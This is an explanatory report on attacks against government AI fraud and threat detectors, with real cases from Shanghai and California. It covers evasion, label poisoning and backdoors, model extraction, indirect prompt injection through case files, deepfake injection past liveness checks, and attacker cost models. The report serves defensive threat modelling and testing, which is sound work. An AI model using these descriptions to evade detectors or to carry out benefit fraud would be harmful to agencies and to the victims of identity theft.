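# Attacks on government AI for fraud detection and public security, and how to defend and test it

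## How governments use AI to find fraud and threats, and how it can be attacked

Governments use machine learning to decide which benefit claims, payments, travellers and network events to examine more closely. A model trained on past cases, called a *detector*, scores each new case on how likely it is to involve fraud or a threat. Officials or automatic rules then act on the high scores.

Unlike most other uses of machine learning, fraud and threat detectors score some people who want them to fail. Some applicants change what they submit after a claim fails, and they may have the time and money to try many times. *Adversarial machine learning* is the study of deliberate attempts to fool, corrupt or copy a model. Its common vocabulary in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,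 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences.

### One claim, from application to retraining

A person claiming unemployment benefit fills in an online form with their name, date of birth, address, last employer, earnings and bank account, and may upload a payslip. The agency's system also records details the claimant didn't enter, such as the time of filing and the device's internet address.

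The system then checks the claimant's identity by comparing the details with records at other institutions. Many programmes also compare a live picture of the claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document, and attackers try to get past this step with masks and deepfakes.

The detector then turns the record into a score, say between 0 and 1. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, a commentary for the Program Integrity Alliance, Miller gives the example of a claim filed at 3 a.m. from a new internet address, with a recently changed bank account. Such a claim may resemble past frauds more than one filed in business hours from a long-established account. No single detail proves fraud, but the score measures how closely the combination matches earlier cases.

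Next the agency applies a *threshold*. A score above it produces a *flag*, which sends the claim to review or stops it, while a claim that scores below it goes through without review. Officials set the threshold, which is as much a policy choice as a statistical one, because a lower threshold catches more fraud but also holds up more honest people.

In review, a staff member asks for pay records, calls the employer and decides on the claim. If the claim turns out to be honest, the flag was a *false positive*, and the review has delayed the claimant's money. Thomas, chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), argued in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that agencies need a "human in the loop" as well as reliable data to apply AI properly to fraud.

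Claims that pass go forward for payment. In the US, the Treasury Department's Do Not Pay service then screens some of them again, comparing payees with lists of people who should not be paid, such as the dead. GovCIO Media & Research's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments* describes the service's layers as eligibility checks, identity verification and a last review before the money leaves government accounts.

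Finally, the agency records an outcome, fraud or honest, and from time to time it retrains the detector on these outcomes, or *labels*. This retraining has a weakness even when nobody attacks it, because agencies mostly investigate the claims they flag. A fraudulent claim that scored below the threshold gets paid, and it is recorded as honest unless an audit or a complaint from an identity theft victim exposes it. The next version of the detector then learns to treat similar claims as honest.

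### The same loop in other fields

Tax authorities, health insurers, police forces and airports use variants of this sequence. In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs uses a system called Connect to link tax returns with bank, property and other records and pick out returns worth an inquiry. The US Medicare programme scores doctors' and hospitals' bills before it pays them. In Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, Thomas reports that one sign of fraud is a set of claims that is unreasonable given the places or times involved. London's Metropolitan Police compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. At US airports, scanners build a three-dimensional image of each bag, and software marks items that could be explosives. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency looks for unusual events in the traffic of federal civilian networks.

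Attackers can alter different inputs in each of these systems. A claimant can change the fields on a form, a traveller can change what is in a bag and how it is packed, and an intruder can change the timing and shape of network traffic. The number of known cases also varies. A benefits agency has thousands of confirmed frauds to learn from, whereas an airport has almost no real bombs and must train and test its scanners on staged ones.

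### How much fraud there is, and how much of it AI catches

GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) gives the broadest US estimate of the federal government's direct losses to fraud, $233 billion to $521 billion a year. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, used data for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and combined court-confirmed fraud, suspected fraud that agencies had detected, and an allowance for undetected fraud. It then ran a simulation many times under different assumptions, and 90% of the results fell within that range.

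The range is wide because much of the fraud cannot be observed. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, disagreed with the estimate, but GAO stood by it. The estimate excludes fraud against federal revenue, such as tax evasion. It equals 3 to 7% of average federal obligations, but GAO warned against applying those percentages to any single agency or programme because the risk varies so much between them. Officials therefore cannot use them to work out how much fraud a detector should find in a particular programme.

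The fraud figure often appears beside a smaller one, the $186 billion in *improper payments* that federal agencies estimated for fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026). These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Many are honest mistakes, whereas fraud requires wilful misrepresentation. The improper-payment figure also covers only some programmes (64 in 2025), so neither number is a subset of the other.

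Claims about what AI has saved need more care still. Miller writes that machine learning helped the Treasury to prevent and recover over $4 billion in fiscal 2024, against $652 million the year before, and later cites the $4 billion as proof that AI-driven analytics work. The Treasury's own breakdown, which CDO Magazine reproduced, has four parts:

- $2.5 billion prevented by identifying and prioritising high-risk transactions
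- $1 billion recovered by using machine learning to identify cheque fraud faster
- $500 million prevented by wider risk-based screening
- $180 million prevented by changes to the payment-processing schedule

Only $1 billion of the $4 billion total is explicitly attributed to machine learning, though the technology may have contributed to some of the rest. Gizmodo's *US Treasury Says AI Tools Prevented $1 Billion of Fraud in 2024* reports that the department said expanded machine learning helped to detect and prevent "billions", and Government Executive (2024) attributes the $4 billion "in part" to such tools. But no published figure supports crediting AI with the whole sum, and the Treasury recovered the $1 billion after the fraud rather than stopping the payments in advance.

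The sixfold rise is also a poor measure of AI's progress. For fiscal 2023, the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI* claimed over $375 million recovered through AI against cheque fraud, so the like-for-like growth to $1 billion is a little under threefold. Even this comparison is rough, because Government Executive puts the recovered part of that year's total at $346.2 million, less than the Treasury had already credited to AI alone.

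Simpler tools have done well by comparison. Thomas notes that the Small Business Administration used a rules-based tool, with no AI, to find $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that had gone to ineligible recipients or unauthorised uses. Do Not Pay, whose core is data matching, helped agencies prevent, detect or recover $11.7 billion in potential improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Attackers get past fixed rules and trained models in different ways, so an agency that treats the two alike will test for the wrong weaknesses.

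Two new American units are drawing more of this data together. One is the Justice Department's National Fraud Detection Center, which was previewed in a memorandum of 13 August 2026 and later launched. Prosecutors lead the center, which looks for schemes that run across several federal programmes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the center's partners include the FBI, the Treasury, tax investigators, the inspectors general of most large benefit-paying departments and seven states. This should make it easier to spot a suspect who appears under one company name in a federal case and another in a state case.

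The Threat Disruption Center, part of the Homeland Security Task Force, deals with fraud against individuals. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* reports that the center's investigators get tools to sort victims' complaints and map the criminal groups responsible, and that partner companies can pause payments or take down websites. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Both accounts describe analytics and shared technology, but neither specifies how much of the work trained models do. Pooling data helps detection, but it probably also makes an attack more harmful, since a false record in a shared system can mislead every agency that relies on it.

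### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and loses $5,000 on each fraudulent claim it pays. Its detector flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. Assume, optimistically, that reviewers always reach the right answer.

| Claims in a month (invented) | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
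| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The agency loses $1 million a month to the 200 frauds the detector misses, compared with $5 million without a detector. But only 800 of the 2,780 flagged cases (29%) are fraud, so reviewers spend most of their time on honest people. This happens because honest cases far outnumber fraudulent ones. The detector wrongly flags only 2% of the 99,000 honest cases, but that is 1,980 cases, more than twice the 800 it correctly flags by catching 80% of the 1,000 frauds.

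*Accuracy*, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is misleading here. This detector is right about 800 frauds and 97,020 honest claims, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A detector that never flags anything would be right about all 99,000 honest claims and score 99%, but the agency would lose the full $5 million. A supplier who advertises 99% accuracy on a problem like this may be selling a detector that catches no fraud.

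Two other ratios are more useful. *Precision* is the share of flags that are fraud, here 29%. *Recall* is the share of fraud that the detector flags, here 80%. Moving the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. If a stricter threshold flagged 600 frauds and 396 honest claims, precision would rise to 60% and recall would fall to 60%. Reviewers would have about a third as many claims to check, but losses would double to $2 million.

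PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes all such trade-offs in one number. To calculate it, an analyst takes past cases with known outcomes, works out precision and recall at every possible threshold, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. A detector that ranks every fraud above every honest claim scores 1, while one that assigns scores at random gets about the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.01 in the example. A PR-AUC of 0.3 would therefore be far better than chance, although it looks poor to anyone used to the more common ROC-AUC, on which chance is 0.5. ROC-AUC compares recall with the rate of false positives among honest cases, so a 2% rate looks small even though it gives reviewers 1,980 false flags to check.

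PR-AUC depends on how common fraud is in the test data, so scores from two programmes with different fraud rates are not comparable. PR-AUC also averages over thresholds that would flag more cases than an agency could ever have the staff to review. In addition to PR-AUC, a buyer would want to see precision and recall at the threshold the agency intends to use.

### The four kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether they happen during training or after the model goes into use, and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. They also separate predictive AI, which includes detectors, from generative AI, which includes the language models that can read claims and case files.

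*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained detector misses it. Much of the research concerns images, where a change too small for a person to notice can change a model's output. Attackers have less scope to alter a benefit claim, because it has a limited number of fields and must remain valid. Evasion outside the laboratory also tends to be cruder than in the research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that had passed 4,600 uncertain images to analysts. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. Fraud investigators described similarly simple methods to Miller. They said criminal networks send in hundreds of scripted applications, move to the call centre when the online ones fail, and vary the script until something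 works. Her evidence comes from interviews and includes no counts, but it describes evasion by trial and error against real government systems.

*Poisoning* means corrupting the data or labels from which a detector learns. It can make the model less accurate overall, or cause errors only in a few cases the attacker chooses. A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. To use a backdoor, the attacker must influence both the training data and a later claim that contains the pattern.

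Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. Their documented cases are a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, Gmail's spam filter (to which attackers sent millions of emails), and a service that classifies malicious software. None is a government fraud detector. Miller describes a fraud network that seeds two years of claims before a benefits agency trains a new model, but that case is hypothetical. Still, the models in all three real cases kept learning from material that outsiders supplied, as a benefits agency's model does. The agency, not the claimant, labels the claims, which should help. But undetected fraud is labeled "honest" by default, so an attacker's successful claims become training examples that could help later ones pass.

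In *model extraction*, an attacker builds a working copy of a detector from its answers to many inputs. The attacker can then test claims on the copy privately and without risk. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks. They cite proofs that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. But a fraudster needs only a copy that is accurate for the few kinds of claim they plan to file.

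*Prompt injection* is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction when it reads material such as a supporting letter or a tip. NIST's taxonomy lists it under generative AI and distinguishes *indirect* prompt injection, where the text reaches the model inside a document or other outside material, from attacks by the model's own user. The indirect form matters most for an agency whose staff use a language model to summarise files that strangers have written.

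The difficulty of each of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. With full knowledge (*white-box*), the attacker has the model, its settings and its training data. Few outsiders ever have that much, and testers assume it mainly to find the worst case. With no knowledge (*black-box*), the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the results. Partial knowledge (*gray-box*) is anything in between. It is probably the usual position of a serious benefit fraudster, who can read the application form and the eligibility rules but not the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a model. That many queries are easy to send to an online service that answers instantly, but much harder to send to a benefits agency, where each query is a claim that needs an identity and may take weeks to produce an answer.

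On the path of a claim, the attacks fall as follows.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Evasion; prompt injection if a language model reads the documents | Fields and documents in the attacker's own claims |
| Identity check | Evasion with a false face or document | What the camera or upload channel receives |
| Score and threshold | Evasion takes effect here | Nothing further |
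| Review | Overload of staff; prompt injection through the case file | The number of claims, or the text in them |
| Payment or refusal | Model extraction | Enough claims to compare those paid with those refused |
| Recorded outcome | Poisoning of labels | Frauds that stay hidden, or access to the case records |
| Retraining | Poisoning, including backdoors | A share of the training data, or a supplier's model |

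Evasion would be hard to see in the agency's own statistics. Suppose that in the invented example fraudsters learn to disguise half of the claims that the detector used to catch, so that it flags 400 frauds a month instead of 800. Losses rise from $1 million to $3 million. But the agency records the 600 missed frauds as honest claims, so the only errors it counts are the 1,980 false positives, and the accuracy it calculates stays at 98.02%. The number of confirmed frauds halves, which a manager could easily mistake for a fall in fraud. The agency could only discover the mistake by fully checking some of the claims that the detector did not flag.

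## Working out who would attack the system and what they can change

A *threat model* is a written account of who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. An agency should write one before it tests a detector, because a detector that withstands an unlikely attacker may still fail against the usual ones. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, describe the attackers of payment-card systems by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a benefits programme it helps to split capabilities further, into the answers attackers get back, the number of attempts they can make and the inputs they can change. The procedure then has six steps:

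1. List the attackers and what each of them wants.
2. For each one, write down what they know, what they learn from an attempt and how often they can try.
3. Go through every input to the detector and record who controls it.
4. Estimate whether an attempt pays, and what would stop it paying.
5. Trace the ways to get money that never touch the detector.
6. Compare the result with published attacks, and decide which events will reopen the document.

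### The attackers

GAO's *Organized Fraud*, published in July 2025, divides the groups that defraud US public programmes into three types. Criminal enterprises work like companies, with one cell buying stolen identities, another filing applications and a third moving the money. The second type forms around a programme and includes its recipients, staff or contractors, often with outside helpers such as tax preparers. Groups of the third type are smaller and opportunistic, and may start, for instance, when someone learns of a scheme and recruits friends for a fee. The types overlap, so a threat model that lists rings and insiders only as separate attackers will miss a ring that has recruited an insider.

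GAO also reviewed court documents and Justice Department statements from March 2020 to December 2024. Of 1,875 people convicted of pandemic fraud, 46% faced conspiracy charges, which suggests they worked in organised groups. That figure probably understates the share of fraud that groups commit, because prosecutors can more easily convict a local claimant than a ring abroad.

Brokers are easy to overlook as attackers because they are neither claimants nor staff. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical dishonest broker who resells a government-backed service and has legitimate access to the agency's risk model. The broker queries the model repeatedly, without any customer in need, until the risk threshold becomes clear.

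The list for the unemployment programme in the running example might look like this. Each entry is a judgement, and the agency should record its reason for it.

| Attacker | Aim | Knowledge | Answers they get | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone claimant | One payment, usually in their own name | The form and the eligibility rules | Paid or refused, with a letter | A few |
| Organised ring | Many payments | The same, plus results of past claims and advice sold online | Outcomes of many claims, which it can compare | Hundreds or thousands, until identities or bank accounts run out |
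| Intermediary | Fees or kickbacks | Outcomes for many real clients | Sometimes a score or risk band | As many as its normal business can hide |
| Insider | Bribes or a share of payments | Perhaps the score, threshold and review rules | Case notes, straight away | As many as colleagues fail to notice |
| Hostile state | Money, disruption or personal data | Possibly stolen code or records | The same as a ring, plus whatever it steals | Limited by patience more than money |

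GAO names the North Korean government as a significant threat to public programmes. A state may also want the programme to stop working, and would then try to create false positives. Lunghi and colleagues class this as an attack on availability. It needs different tests from an attack that aims to get a false claim paid.

### Which fields an attacker can change

A *changeable field* is an input that the attacker can set or influence. The table below sorts the example claim's fields by where the detector gets them.

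| Field | Source | What changing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Address, phone number | Claimant states it | Typing something else |
| Payslip | Claimant states it | A forgery that agrees with the other fields |
| Time of filing, internet address | Claimant sets it, agency's system records it | Filing at another hour, disguising the location |
| Name, date of birth | Third party confirms it (identity records) | A real person's stolen details |
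| Last employer, earnings | Third party confirms it (employer or tax records) | A colluding employer or a shell company |
| Bank account | Third party confirms it (the bank) | A recruited account holder |
| Earlier claims and payments | Agency holds it | Months of building a history, or a stolen account |
| Date of last change to bank details | Agency holds it | Waiting after the change |
| Number of claims that share an address or account | Agency holds it | Separate details for every claim |

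Designers commonly mistake the third row for agency data because the agency's own computers log the time and the internet address, but the claimant decides both. In the earlier example of the 3 a.m. claim, the claimant could easily change the hour and the internet address, and could hide the recent switch of bank account by waiting before filing. A detector that relies on these features will catch careless fraudsters and may still score well on past cases.

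Third-party confirmation also has limits, because a match with identity records proves only that the person exists. Someone else may be filing in that person's name. GAO notes that groups seek out the details of people who have died or are homeless, because those identities may not have been reported as stolen.

Agencies also have to confirm applicants' information before paying. During the pandemic, some programmes let applicants certify their own eligibility, which moved fields from the middle of the table to the top. GAO describes one state where a one-time match in November 2020 found 380,000 people who had been granted unemployment benefit but had no recent tax return in the state. Some may have been honest newcomers or first-time filers, but the agency could have asked them about the missing return before it paid.

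The fields at the bottom are the hardest to change. Lunghi and colleagues point out that card-fraud detectors mostly use *aggregated features*, which summarize a customer's habits across many transactions. A thief with a newly stolen card cannot choose those habits. Fields also constrain one another, since earnings must fit the employer and the payslip must fit both. A useful test therefore alters only the fields an attacker can change and checks that the altered claim is still valid.

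### The attacker's sum

For attackers who want money, the agency can estimate whether an attempt is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the agency catches the attempt before it pays, *L* the payment and *c* the cost of trying. Then:

Expected profit per attempt = (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

In the running example, *p* is 0.8 and *L* is $5,000. If each attempt costs $200 in stolen details, forged documents and time, the expected profit per attempt is 0.2 × $5,000 − $200 = $800. Fraud pays even though four in five attempts fail, and the attackers together earn about $800,000 a month from the 1,000 fraudulent claims they make.

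The agency can remove that profit by raising *c* from $200 to $1,000 or by raising *p* to its break-even value, 1 − *c*/*L*, which here is 96%. Improving the detector from 80% to 90%, a large gain by the usual standards, still leaves a profit of $300 per attempt.

Most obstacles that raise *c* also burden honest claimants. A check that takes $10 of each claimant's time and travel would cost the 99,000 honest claimants $990,000 a month, almost as much as the $1 million the agency loses to the frauds it misses. Matching earnings against tax records is better value where the law allows it, because it requires nothing from honest claimants and forces dishonest ones to find an accomplice.

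Punishment adds a term. If *q* is the chance per attempt that the authorities identify and punish the attacker, and *F* is what the punishment costs that person, the expected profit becomes:

(1 − *p*)*L* − *c* − *qF*

To cancel the $800, *qF* must reach $800. For a claimant who files in their own name, the authorities might impose a penalty in one attempt out of ten, so a penalty worth $8,000 would be enough. For a ring abroad that uses other people's names, *q* might be one in 10,000, so the penalty would have to be worth $8 million. The penalty term matters when a caught claim leads to a person. Officials told GAO that criminals regard public programmes as a low-risk target compared with drug trafficking or violent crime, so for rings it is probably safer to leave the penalty out of the calculation.

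The formula has two other weaknesses. It treats *p* as fixed, although *p* is an average over careless and skilled attackers and is lower for the skilled ones. It also doesn't describe attackers who will accept a loss, such as a state that wants to disrupt payments.

### Does AI make attempts cheaper?

A lower *c* adds relatively little profit where fraud already pays well. If half of the $200 goes on writing documents and filling in forms, and AI removes that half, profit per attempt rises only from $800 to $900. The effect is greater in a well-defended programme. At *p* = 97%, an attempt that costs $200 loses $50 on average, while one that costs $100 makes $50. Lower costs can therefore make such a programme worth attacking, and they let attackers make more attempts on any programme with the same budget.

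The evidence that this has happened is mostly testimony. Federal and state officials told GAO that groups use bots and AI to submit large volumes of applications within minutes, often with the same documents, which leaves reviewers less time for each one. An official at another agency said groups may use these tools to file claims seconds or minutes apart. GAO adds that the tools can let an individual operate at a level similar to a group. These accounts are informed, but they concern speed and volume and don't distinguish AI from ordinary scripts, which could produce the same burst of claims.

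Miller goes further, writing that AI cuts the trial-and-error process from weeks to hours and that software agents that complete an application from start to finish could be built today. She gives no measurement for either claim. Vendors give similar warnings. ExecutiveGov's *Socure Report Warns of AI-Enabled Fraud Rings Targeting Federal Agencies* covers a report by Socure, which sells identity verification and so benefits if agencies believe the warning.

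None of these sources compares the cost of an application with and without AI. GAO's count of convictions is firmer evidence, but it doesn't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't. An agency therefore has to treat *c* as a range. With a $5,000 payment, the break-even *p* is 96% if a try costs $200, 98% at $100 and 99.6% at $20. If a defence is adequate only when *c* is at the top of its range, the threat model should record this.

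The agency's records can narrow the range. GAO lists scale, connections and outliers as signs of organised fraud. An agency can track the first two over time by counting how many applications arrive within a minute of each other and how many reuse a document or an address. A steady rise in both would suggest that attempts are getting easier to make, whatever the cause.

### Routes around the model

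Attackers want the payment, and fooling the detector is only one way to get it. GAO's cases and interviews include several others.

A state official described groups that respond to a denial by phoning customer service, or a state representative, and pressuring staff to release the money.

**Stolen accounts.** Unemployment officials in one state found fraudsters using genuine claimants' passwords to redirect benefits to another bank account. The claim and its history are genuine, so a detector that scores claims only at filing will miss the theft. The state watches for changes to bank details and contacts the claimant to confirm them.

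**Insiders.** Someone who can approve a case or edit a record can get a fraudulent claim through without a forged payslip. Programme managers told GAO that they separate duties and assign cases to staff at random, so that an insider cannot choose which claims to handle.

**Linked or exempt programmes.** In many programmes, people who qualify for one benefit qualify for another with fewer checks, so a fraudster who gets past the weakest check can claim both. Officials in one state said that fraudsters may enrol in Medicaid to qualify for food assistance, which is easier to turn into cash.

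**Theft after payment.** Prosecutors accused one group of copying the benefit cards of people who received food and cash assistance and stealing over $181 million from them between June 2022 and February 2024. All of the stolen benefits may have first been paid to eligible people.

These routes can matter more than the detector's quality. If 300 of the 1,000 monthly frauds in the running example move to a telephone channel that nobody scores, the detector still catches 80% of the 700 that remain online. Its reported recall is unchanged, but 440 frauds succeed and monthly losses rise from $1 million to $2.2 million. Improving online recall to 90% would save $350,000 a month, while scoring the telephone claims with the existing detector would save $1.2 million a month if it worked equally well on them.

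Agencies tend to overlook such shifts when different teams own the channels. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, describe the same problem at banks, where fraud analysts and cyber defenders each see a different part of an incident and the fraudster moves between the two. The threat model should therefore name an owner for each route, including routes that involve no AI.

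### Using MITRE ATLAS, and what it leaves out

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a free catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) recommends it for threat assessments and internal red teaming. ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. *Tactics* are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to a model, and *techniques* are ways to achieve them. ATLAS also includes case studies and mitigations.

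MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains each technique's evidence rating. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and *realized* if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

An official would take one attacker from the list at a time. A benefits ring, for example, reaches the model only by filing claims, which ATLAS counts as indirect access through a service. That rules out techniques that need the model's internal settings, unless the ring has an insider or the supplier has published the model. ATLAS lists searching technical publications for how an organisation uses AI as a reconnaissance technique, and rates it as demonstrated, so the official can check what the agency and its supplier have published. The official would then add each technique that has not been ruled out to the threat model,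 with its rating, the nearest case and a possible defence.

The rating covers a technique's use against any AI system in the world, though, so a technique that criminals have used against a chatbot may be useless against a benefits detector. It is more dangerous to dismiss a technique because it is rated only "feasible", since criminals may have used it without any victim publishing the incident.

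The selection of cases makes that likely. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes 39 cases numbered CS0027 to CS0065. Of these, 28 are exercises by researchers and 11 are real incidents, and none involves a model that scores claims or payments. The collection grew from 33 cases in September 2025 to at least 67, and nearly all of the additions involve language models or software agents. The older cases do include government systems. For example, MITRE's fact sheet cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system.

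The mix of contributors helps to explain the pattern. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) thanks 16 organisations for their part in the latest phase of work. Five are banks, most of the others are technology, security or consulting firms, and none is a government agency. Some cases also come from companies that sell defences against the attacks they report. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that one case, on fooling remote identity checks with deepfakes, came from the internal red team of iProov, a face-verification company, which ran the attack in a test environment. The attack may well work elsewhere, but the case is weak evidence of how often criminals succeed with it.

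MITRE's newer catalogue of fraud, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), fills part of the gap by listing what fraudsters do in real incidents, whether or not AI is involved. The first version covers only fraud against banks, and only incidents that include a cyber technique and have effects the bank could see. A benefits agency would still have to add paper claims, linked eligibility and people whom a group has pressed into selling their benefits.

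### How threat models go wrong

Some threat models assume attackers know more than they really do. White-box tests are useful, but a team that runs nothing else may spend its budget on subtle mathematical attacks and neglect crude ones. MITRE records that the phishing pages mentioned earlier, with brand logos altered by hand, fooled the model that looks for brand impersonation, but other parts of the detection system still flagged them. A test of that model alone would not have shown that the system still caught the pages.

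Others assume too little persistence from the attacker. The failure of one altered claim is weak evidence that a ring able to file 50 would also fail. Suppose the agency catches 98% of a ring's first 50 claims, and the ring loses an average of $100 per claim, or $5,000 in total. If those claims reveal a version that the agency catches only half the time, each later claim earns an average of $2,300, and three of them more than cover the loss. Medicare officials told GAO that suppliers had billed for catheters to test the payment process, then increased the number and size of their claims. The Medicare agency reported that it stopped over 99% of the payments, worth more than $4.2 billion, so small trial claims can also serve as a warning.

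The last mistake is to assume a single attacker who never changes. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues exclude poisoning because they assume the attacker faces a model that has finished training. That holds for a model the agency never updates, but the detector in the running example learns from each new batch of outcomes. Lunghi and colleagues give poisoning little weight, arguing that card systems process too many transactions for fraudsters to shift the training data. A programme with 100,000 claims a month needs to check its own numbers before relying on that conclusion.

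GAO found that fraud groups switch schemes and programmes when an agency detects them or when another target pays better. The threat model should therefore list the events that trigger a review: a new application channel, a new data source, a retrained detector, a rule relaxed in an emergency, or a sudden fall in confirmed fraud. In the US, programme managers and oversight bodies have met since 2021 to discuss fraud controls before new programmes launch, when the agency can still decide which fields it will confirm before paying.

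## Securing remote identity checks against fakes

A match with identity records doesn't show who is applying, so many programmes also check the applicant remotely, using a photograph of an identity document and a picture of the applicant's face.

### What each stage proves

The check usually has four stages, though suppliers arrange them in different orders.

- *Document reading* extracts the text and portrait from a photograph of, say, a driving licence, and looks for signs of forgery, such as a barcode that disagrees with the printed text. A pass is evidence that the document is genuine.
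- *Face matching* compares the portrait with a selfie. A pass means that both pictures show the same person, but not that the portrait belongs on that licence.
- The *liveness check* looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. Active versions ask the person to turn their head or follow a prompt, while passive versions only analyse the picture.
- *Record lookup* compares the details with those at an institution such as the licensing office. A pass shows that the details are accurate, whoever supplied them.

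*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's requirements for identity checks at three levels of assurance. An applicant can reach level 1 without a face comparison, for example by returning a code the agency sent to an address associated with the document. Level 3 requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant on site, so a fully remote check can reach level 2 at most. NIST designed level 2 to withstand "basic" falsification of evidence. An agency that expects skilled forgers therefore has a reason to see some applicants in person.

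### Which stage can catch which fake

In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a face on a screen or a mask. Liveness checks are meant to catch these fakes. In a *biometric injection attack*, the attacker feeds false images into the identity check in place of the camera's output. These images have no paper edge or screen glare for the liveness software to detect, so the agency also needs evidence that the images it receives came from a real camera.

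*Deepfakes* are pictures, video or speech that AI has generated or altered to imitate someone. A fraudster can use them in either attack, by playing one on a screen in front of the camera or by injecting it. A supplier who claims to stop deepfakes may have tested for only one of these attacks.

A *face morph* is one photograph that blends two people's faces and matches both. If an accomplice submits a morph with a passport application, the issuer may print it on a genuine passport, which both people can then use. A *synthetic identity* is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. A fraudster using one can put their own face on a forged licence, then show the same face live to the camera.

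| Fake | Document reading | Face match | Liveness check | Record lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, screen or mask of the victim | No | No | Yes | No |
| Injected video of the victim | No | No | Only with checks on the camera and device | No |
| Morph on a genuine document | No | Only with a morph detector | No | Only if the issuer has an older photograph |
| Synthetic identity with a forged document | Yes, if the forgery shows | No | No | Yes, unless the invented person has built up records |
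| Stolen identity, with the attacker's portrait on a forged document | Yes, if the forgery shows | No | No | Only if it includes the issuer's photograph |

The first two rows of the table apply to an attacker who has a good copy of the victim's document. Morphs are the hardest to catch because the document is genuine and the person is live. The best place to stop them is the issuing office, where staff can take the photograph themselves.

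### Shanghai, California and a laboratory test

In Shanghai, a criminal group got past the face check on a government tax platform. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* cites local prosecutors and the Xinhua Daily Telegraph for the details. The group bought personal details and high-definition photographs, and turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. It sent these videos to the platform in place of the phone camera's picture. The group's shell company issued false tax invoices to clients.

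The face match worked as intended, since the video showed the right face. The liveness check failed because it accepted prepared movements as proof of a live person, and apparently nothing verified that the video came from a camera.

Prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. But AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, claims that the fraudsters "collected" $77 million, and the MITRE fact sheet mentioned earlier calls a similar sum a loss. The prosecutors' figure is more reliable, but it doesn't measure the group's income or the tax lost.

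The California case involved no false video. According to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California), Eric Jaklitsch used stolen identities to file at least 180 fraudulent unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021, seeking more than $7.5 million. The state's Employment Development Department, which used the private company ID.me to verify claimants, approved dozens of the claims. The department and the federal government together lost at least $3.4 million.

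PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case, reports that Jaklitsch got the claims through by uploading selfies with fake driving licences, which combined his victims' details with photographs of himself in wigs. The face match was correct because both pictures showed him, and a liveness check would have found a live person. The document check, however, wrongly accepted the forged licences. Comparing his photographs with the portraits that licensing offices held for the victims could have exposed him.

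He also used one face for many names. ID.me investigated, identified him and referred the case to federal law enforcement. Frank on Fraud, a fraud blog, reports that the company connected the claims through features he repeated in his selfies. According to the blog, the investigation began in December 2020, when ID.me had linked him to 78 claims. If that is right, the scheme continued for a year after the company spotted it, so the agency also needed a faster way to act on a match.

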